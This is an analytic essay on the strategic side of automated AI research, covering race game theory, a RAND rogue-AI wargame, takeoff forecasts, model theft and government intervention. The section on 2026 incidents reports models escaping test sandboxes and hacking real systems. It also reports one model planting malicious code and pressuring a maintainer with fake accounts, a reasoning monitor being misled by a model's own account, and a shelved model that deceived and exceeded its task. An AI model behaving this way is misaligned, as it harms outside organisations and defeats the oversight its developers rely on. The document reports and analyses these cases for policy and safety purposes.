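| What happens | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
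| Only this country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 54 |
| Only the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 74 rather than 60 if the rival doesn't accelerate, and 50 rather than 26 if the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if neither did.

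When the cost is 30, a country does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 60 and accelerating yields 54. If the rival accelerates, accelerating yields 30 and holding back yields 6. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, so the countries need to agree on restraint, the better outcome, and believe each other. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

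No cost is high enough to remove the bad outcome from this model. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries will pay c anyway, and all that a country can still change is its chance of finishing first. It should therefore hold back only if

(probability that the rival holds back) × c > 24.

To cooperate, a government would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would cooperate too if the harm is set at 30, but only 10% sure if it is set at 240. Convincing both governments that the danger is large would therefore help, and so would letting each verify what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues recommend both, and doubt that cooperation would last without verification.

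### When the winner isn't in control

In the basic model, the harm from haste falls on both countries whoever wins, and much of the result depends on this. If each country suffered only from its own haste, as it would from an accident in its own factory, holding back would spare it the harm, c, whatever its rival did. With c at 30, both would hold back without a treaty. Because the harm is shared, a country can't protect itself just by being careful.

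Abraham and colleagues suggest extending the model to cases where two hasty projects are more dangerous than one. Suppose one lowers everyone's payoff by 10 and two lower it by 40. If a rival has already accelerated, a country that joins it loses another 30 to gain 24, so it would rather stay out. It would still prefer to accelerate if its rival didn't. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to persuade the other that it won't give way, and both may end up worse off if neither does.

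The larger problem is that c reduces the winner's and the loser's payoffs by the same amount, so finishing first is still worth 80 more than finishing second, however terrible the accident. That might fit a disaster that the winner survives with an obedient AI, but it doesn't fit an AI that obeys nobody, because then the winner gets no first-mover payoff.

To include this case, replace c with a probability, u, that an accelerated race produces an AI nobody controls, which leaves both countries with nothing. Joining a rival that has already accelerated is then worth

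(1 − u)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If u is zero, this is 24, as before. If u is 50% it is 12, and if u is 90% it is 2.4. If joining the race also costs a country 5 in money and talent, a country whose rival is racing should stay out once u is above about 79%. In the original model, a country should never stay out while its rival races. Ignoring the cost of 5, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back once u is above about 29%.

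A government that shared the more pessimistic safety researchers' estimates would therefore have a selfish reason not to race, while one that put u at 5% would go ahead. The more confident government could also lead the other to race. If one puts u at 5% and accelerates, a rival that puts it at 40% still gains 14.4 by joining in, or 9.4 after the cost of 5. The RAND model can't represent this disagreement because it assumes that both countries see the risks the same way. The paper lists this among its limitations.

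### Repeating the choice

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, in which case the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country gets C if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

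If each country has to pick one pace and keep it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the example with a cost of 10, the expression in square brackets is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 1.6. Mutual restraint must therefore earn a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. This condition is hard to meet, because a country that rushes its products to market will often earn more for a while.

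Cooperation is easier if the countries can punish each other. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With its terms rearranged, the condition for this to work is

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by cheating and starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains before the other country responds. Let C be 5, D be 4 and F be 7. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 5.1, so a country loses more than it gains by cheating. When the chance is 50%, the left side is 11 and the right side is 13.5, so it gains more than it loses. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the chance of AGI in the next round passes about 40%.

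Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange while AGI seems far away, which is also when governments have the least reason to seek it. A strong research feedback loop could shorten the time available for an agreement, but the model leaves this out. In the model, accelerating affects which country finishes first and how dangerous the result is, but p stays the same even if both countries accelerate in every round, so AGI arrives no sooner.

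The punishment also depends on noticing that the other side has cheated, and satellite photographs can't reveal what a laboratory's chips are doing.

### A robot insurgency

RAND has also asked officials and analysts what they would do after control had been lost. Starting in spring 2025, it ran a second "Day After" game, Robot Insurgency, four times for two hours each. Of the 50 participants across all four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. As in Two Moonshots, they played the president's senior national security advisers.

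The first turn begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

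Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so if it wrongly blamed China in the first week, it might have lost the partner it would need most a week later.

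The players therefore looked for steps that would be sensible in every case, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centers and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a way to communicate if the AI had compromised ordinary networks.

The players had much less idea how to shut anything down. Private companies own most of the machines, many of which come from abroad, and they had no list of which to disconnect first. Their ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In two of the runs, players discussed what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared this would wreck equipment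 the country would need for its recovery.

Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible by that stage. This suggests that prevention matters far more than a good emergency plan, but the game offers little evidence about prevention because it starts after the AI has escaped. The players never see the laboratory that built it or the checks that failed. They respond to the AI as they would to a foreign attacker, with the added difficulty that nobody knows its goals. The game also can't show how likely an escape is, since RAND wrote it into the scenario.

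### Models that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported actual failures, though much smaller ones. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three more cases, and the company later found a fourth. In each of Anthropic's four cases, a model taking part in a hacking exercise gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. They also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

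The models had written in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated, and at first Anthropic largely believed them. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this explanation was too generous to the models. It found biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified their actions, and recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing a task despite the harm it could do. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. When investigators replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

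Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for the deliberate version of the argument about successors, and fit the accidental version better. An AI researcher with the same bias might conclude that a new training method is safe because that conclusion lets it finish the task.

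The bias also affected one of the checks. A new monitoring system that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that no real person could be harmed. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior. A laboratory that uses AI to check AI would be wise not to rely on the checked system's own account of its actions.

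Other findings suggest that such flaws don't inevitably grow. The bias did not become more common during training, and it has generally declined from one public Anthropic model to the next. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. But Anthropic couldn't identify the cause of the bias, and its pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious it was. People still made the main training decisions for these models, so the improvement doesn't show what would happen if AI made those decisions.

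The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident during testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, during an exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that the problem affected 10 of 122 runs and involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

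The institute then recreated the incident in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify an automated researcher by questioning it, because the model might give all the right answers about proper research and then ignore them ten hours into a difficult task.

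Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence even though the models often reasoned that they were in a test. This advice seems sound, because a model that can wrongly conclude that a real network is simulated could do the same in a real laboratory. But the models had instructions to break into something, and none of these incidents happened while an AI was doing AI research, so the rates of attack can't be applied to that work.

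### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting what it had done.

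OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. An automated researcher needs that ability more than almost any other, but to be safe to leave alone it must also stay within its task and report its results honestly. The model appears to have improved at working alone while getting worse at both of these. This is one model from one company, and Anthropic's newer models improved on a related test, but it shows that developers can't assume each generation will behave better than the last.

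The cancellation is also evidence that checks can work. OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model, and gave up a major product as a result. However, a company can cancel a release and still use the model in its own research. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". For automated research, safety inside the company matters more, because a model that does AI research can influence its successors even if it is never released.

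Reviews of a model before internal use may be much shorter than the tasks it then performs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using an earlier model more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored use. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a one-day review could end before one long task did. The Institute recommends introducing models in stages, monitoring them continuously and requiring fresh approval at intervals, much as a careful armed force would treat a new weapon, except that the approval would never be final.

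### How governments responded

Britain's AISI responded first by correcting its own mistakes. It improved the security, isolation and monitoring of its tests, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking exercises. These measures should prevent a repeat of the accident, but they would be harder to apply in an AI company, where a useful automated researcher needs access to code, data and many chips.

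Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House worked with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and technology companies proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Some secrecy may be justified, as the Los Alamos scientists had argued about methods of detecting misbehaving AI. But it also prevents Congress and foreign governments from knowing whether the measures cover the models that companies use only for their own research.

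## What each literature leaves out

Military planners, strategists and safety researchers each simplify different parts of automated AI research to study it. The table compares the assumptions in the main models and doctrines.

| Model or doctrine | Speed of AI progress | Control of the AI | How long a lead lasts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Months to many years from automated coding to superintelligence | Outside the model | Outside the model | One leading company |
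| PLA writing on intelligentized warfare | Mostly gradual | People keep the highest decisions | Few writers ask | Armed forces |
| Hegseth's January 2026 strategy | Rapid, with no stated cause | Delay is worse than "imperfect alignment" | Promises dominance without explaining it | The Pentagon, as a buyer |
| Aschenbrenner | About a year from AGI to superintelligence | Possible if the leader has time to spare | Decisive, unless rivals steal the work | The American and Chinese governments |
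| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Very fast once AI does all the research | Uncertain, and rivals fear both outcomes | Decisive, unless rivals sabotage the project | Rival governments |
| RAND's prisoner's dilemma | The same whatever the countries choose | A shared cost of haste | The winner's payoff stays higher | Two governments |
| Sytsma's economic model | Perhaps three to six times the old rate | The leader keeps control for 20 years | Permanent if the feedback is strong enough | Two national economies |
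| RAND's study of four competitions in future warfare (Burdette and colleagues) | Outside the model | AI mostly serves its owner | Enemies adapt | Opposing armed forces |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Any speed | Little on laboratories losing control | Uncertain | The US government |

### Who owns the models

In most of the security works in the table, a government or an armed force makes the decisions. But companies own the leading AI systems, and in June 2026 the US government tested how far it could overrule one of those companies.

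At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown a few hours later.

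The Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally cover goods such as chips and weapons parts. Its letter to Anthropic required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving a foreign person access. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of the controls unprecedented. The head of the department's export-control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

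Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

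The government took two frontier models off the market within hours by sending a single letter. A strategist could cite this as a reason to treat the state as the main actor, but the government only stopped a product. It didn't acquire a better model for the Pentagon or decide what Anthropic would research next. The order also restricted who could use the models but not for what purpose, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept using them for AI research.

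An order like this could even make automated research less safe. If 40 of a laboratory's 100 safety researchers were foreign nationals, they would lose access to the system they were checking, while the system could keep running.

The government has since intervened more regularly. DW reported that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system, based on a framework that the administration has not published. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the system covers.

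Licensing releases also does little about a model that a company never releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

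The sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results, so it is better evidence of what employees fear than of what the models can do. However, the companies' public achievements support the claim that their internal models are much stronger. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

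If companies kept such AI models internal, the state would be a worse stand-in for the laboratory, because the Pentagon couldn't buy the country's best AI and a rival government would have to guess whether American officials knew what it could do. Withholding the models also wouldn't solve the problem the employees describe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

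Some security writers do take ownership seriously. RAND has published eight scenarios for the world after AGI, which differ partly in how centralized AGI's development and ownership are and in whether the outcome favors the United States. In RAND's Two Moonshots game, a company asks the government for support.

Takeoff modelers have the opposite weakness. They usually model the company in detail but leave out the government, which can interrupt its research. A 19-day halt would set a laboratory back by about a third of a doubling if software efficiency is doubling every two months, and by more than one doubling if it is doubling every two weeks. The AI Futures Project's scenarios include presidents who intervene, but its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

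### What outsiders can see

A government can gather some evidence from outside about how far a foreign laboratory has automated its research. It can estimate the laboratory's chip count from purchases, construction and electricity use. It can also follow job advertisements, read published papers and test every model the laboratory sells.

None of this shows how the company uses its chips. A company with 100,000 chips might use 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. If it moved 20,000 from customers to research, its research computing would rise by half, but its electricity use would hardly change. A new training method that doubled software efficiency would be just as hard to detect, because the company would be running the same chips in the same building.

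Hiring is an ambiguous sign of automation too. A company that stops recruiting junior engineers may have replaced them with AI, or it may be short of money. Model releases show what a company was willing to sell, often months after it built the model. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, needed about 11 weeks of interviews and internal data to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

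Companies do reveal some of their secrets. Every intelligence agency learned from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic had a model well beyond its public ones, at least in mathematics. Accidents can also reveal what companies have. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But an outsider can't tell from a proof or a hack how much AI research the same model is doing.

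Security writers have started to address this. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that AGI might emerge gradually, without outsiders noticing. It recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. This is sensible, but chips are much easier to track than ideas, and a software intelligence explosion needs no additional chips. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to act on, which is a serious problem for any doctrine that specifies when a government should attack.

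Better information might not make the race safer, either. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) formally models states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state can improve its chances of winning by neglecting safety, which raises the risk of a disaster that would harm them all. Learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce that risk or increase it. If two states discover that one is far ahead, the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the follower has less to gain from neglecting safety. If they discover that they are almost level, both have a strong reason to neglect it.

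Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A strong research feedback loop could have that effect by turning a lead of a few weeks into a large gap in capability. This is a reason to be careful about Kreps's conclusion that the greatest danger comes from not knowing what a rival has. If inspectors are going to tell two governments that they are nearly even, it would help if they could also verify that neither is skipping its safety tests.

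### How copying shrinks a lead

A rival that can't see how a model works may still be able to copy its behavior through distillation, which means training its own model, called the student, to imitate the original's answers. This is easier than finding good answers from scratch, which the original model's owner has already paid to do.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation directly threatens the American armed forces because their most advanced systems depend on commercial models. An adversary doesn't need to break into the Pentagon's networks if it can learn from a product that anyone can buy. Export controls on chips are also less effective if copying reduces the computing power needed to catch up.

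Elbaum supports this with a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison understates the cost of copying, because the researchers made the student by training Llama further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation can save a follower a great deal of money, but the follower still needs a good model to start from.

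He also cites the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena ranks models by having people choose which of two answers they prefer. A student model can learn to write answers people like without becoming nearly as good at running experiments, so the leaderboard is weak evidence about automated research.

Unlike a rival that distills a model, a spy who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model at once and doesn't have to wait for its release. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a rival takes four months to distill it, the laboratory keeps its lead on that model for six months. If the rival steals the weights in February, the lead lasts one month. A rival can also steal a model that the laboratory never releases, which it couldn't distill.

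Even with a perfect copy of the model, a thief with a tenth as many chips as the owner could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. The owner would reach the next model sooner, and the thief might then have to steal again.

Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside the leading companies to learn about upcoming models. When the liaisons find an important new capability, the company would give the department exclusive access before the public release. If rivals need four months to distill a public model, a three-month delay would extend the military's lead to seven months. The department would benefit only if it could put the model to use in that time, and the rest of the American economy would have to wait for the release. The liaisons seem the better part of the proposal, because they would give officials some knowledge of unreleased models.

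Safety researchers have considered copying. In 2019, Kokotajlo compared the speed of progress with the speed of leaks, and *AI 2027* describes Chinese spies stealing an American model's weights. But the takeoff models that produce the most widely quoted dates usually include only one laboratory and so leave out theft between rivals.

### How rivals respond

Leaving rivals out also affects forecasts of speed. In the simple takeoff arithmetic, a laboratory whose first doubling takes two months, with r at 1.2, needs about 13 months for ten doublings of software efficiency if nobody interferes. If a rival destroys half of the laboratory's chips after the fifth doubling, about eight months in, the laboratory can run only half as many AI researchers. Each later doubling then takes twice as long as it otherwise would, and the tenth arrives after about 17 months.

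If the rival struck earlier, after the second doubling, less than four months in, the tenth doubling would take about 21 months. The delay would be nearly twice as long, but the rival would have to decide with much less evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun. A government that fears a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to act on weak intelligence. The calculation leaves out rebuilding and the chance that the victim would retaliate against the rival's data centers.

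*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a series of games in which both sides can react. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two economies would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition less stable.

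The result for repeated play differs from that of RAND's earlier prisoner's dilemma model, in which the threat of future punishment could sustain restraint while AGI seemed far off. Countries in the earlier model can only speed up or hold back, while those in Root's can also damage each other. Punishing a rival by joining a race may support cooperation, but punishing it with an attack that invites another may undermine cooperation. Root finds more room for cooperation after adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, because both countries then have a reason to prevent AGI from spreading.

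Researchers on the safety side have also included rivals in their analysis. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), connects China's options to how long a takeoff lasts. If it lasted months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

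This depends on China being able to see the takeoff. A year may be plenty of time to respond if the takeoff shows up in satellite images, but far too little if the main evidence is a change in how a company divides up its chips.

CNAS examines how the American and Chinese governments' choices would change across four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. In case China gets AGI first, CNAS advises the United States, with unusual frankness, to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology, and to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. American writers more often picture China as the country that steals and sabotages.

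Rival governments can also talk to each other. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. None of the takeoff models includes talks between governments that change what a laboratory does next, though a government might prefer negotiation over sabotage.

### Reading one's own plans into a rival's

Intelligence analysts use "mirror-imaging" to mean mistakenly assuming that a rival wants what you want and reasons as you do. An American official who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world may assume that Chinese leaders believe this too, and interpret each new Chinese data center as a step toward AGI.

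Chinese policy doesn't fit that picture well. CNAS considers four interpretations of Beijing's approach and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up the government's priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of what Beijing wants.

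RAND's prisoner's dilemma can show why the mistake matters. In the earlier example, finishing first was worth 80 more than finishing second, and haste left both countries 30 worse off. Each country should then hold back only if it was more than 80% sure its rival would. If China instead cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first, finishing first might be worth only 20 more to it. China should then hold back if it is more than 20% sure that the United States will.

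An American official who assumed that China had the same payoffs as the United States would greatly overestimate how likely China was to race, and might decide to race as a precaution. Once the United States had accelerated, China would still gain 6 by accelerating too, since it could no longer avoid the shared harm. If China did accelerate, the official would see it racing to AGI and conclude that the original fear had been correct.

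An analyst determined not to project American ideas onto China could make the opposite mistake and dismiss real evidence of an AGI program. Chinese companies have their own ambitions, whatever the government's documents emphasize, and some of their present priorities may reflect a shortage of chips and might change if they had more. CNAS says only that AGI isn't China's main goal yet, and that it may never be.

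Safety researchers can also make the mistake of assuming that another government shares their beliefs. The AI Futures Project wrongly expected China's AI projects to merge, which is roughly what someone who shared its beliefs about superintelligence might have ordered in Beijing's place. The best protection is to read what people in the other country write, as Iida, Takagi and Bresnick did with Chinese military articles. Chinese analysts have the same task when they read American documents about "super intelligence".

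### Countries outside the contest

Nearly all of these models include only two countries. Most governments will have to live with AI that someone else builds, and their choices may differ a good deal from those of either leading country.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025, reissued May 2026) for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They find that Europe isn't adequately prepared. European companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. It also pays much more for electricity than the United States, attracts a small share of AI investment and employs few of the leading researchers.

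European governments also know too little about frontier AI development, so they might learn about a research feedback loop only after American and Chinese officials had begun responding to it. Negele and colleagues warn that the EU and its members could have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal.

The June order against Anthropic showed the risk of depending on American models. It was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic shut it down for everyone. A company in Lyon that had built its products on the model could have lost it because of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, and the French government would have had no say. Conner also lists as an open question whether the new American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security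 Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched, and a ban on sharing would remove one of the few ways an allied government can examine such a model early.

Europe has some influence. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American and Taiwanese chip industries both need them. But a threat to withhold new machines would mostly affect chips that factories hadn't yet made. The threat could matter a great deal in a ten-year takeoff but very little in a twelve-month takeoff on existing hardware. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main levers offer only limited influence.

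They recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and how it can contribute to international stability. Draghi's report took about a year. That schedule would be reasonable if AGI arrived in 2035, but if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, European governments would receive the report at about the time AI replaced the coders at the leading companies.
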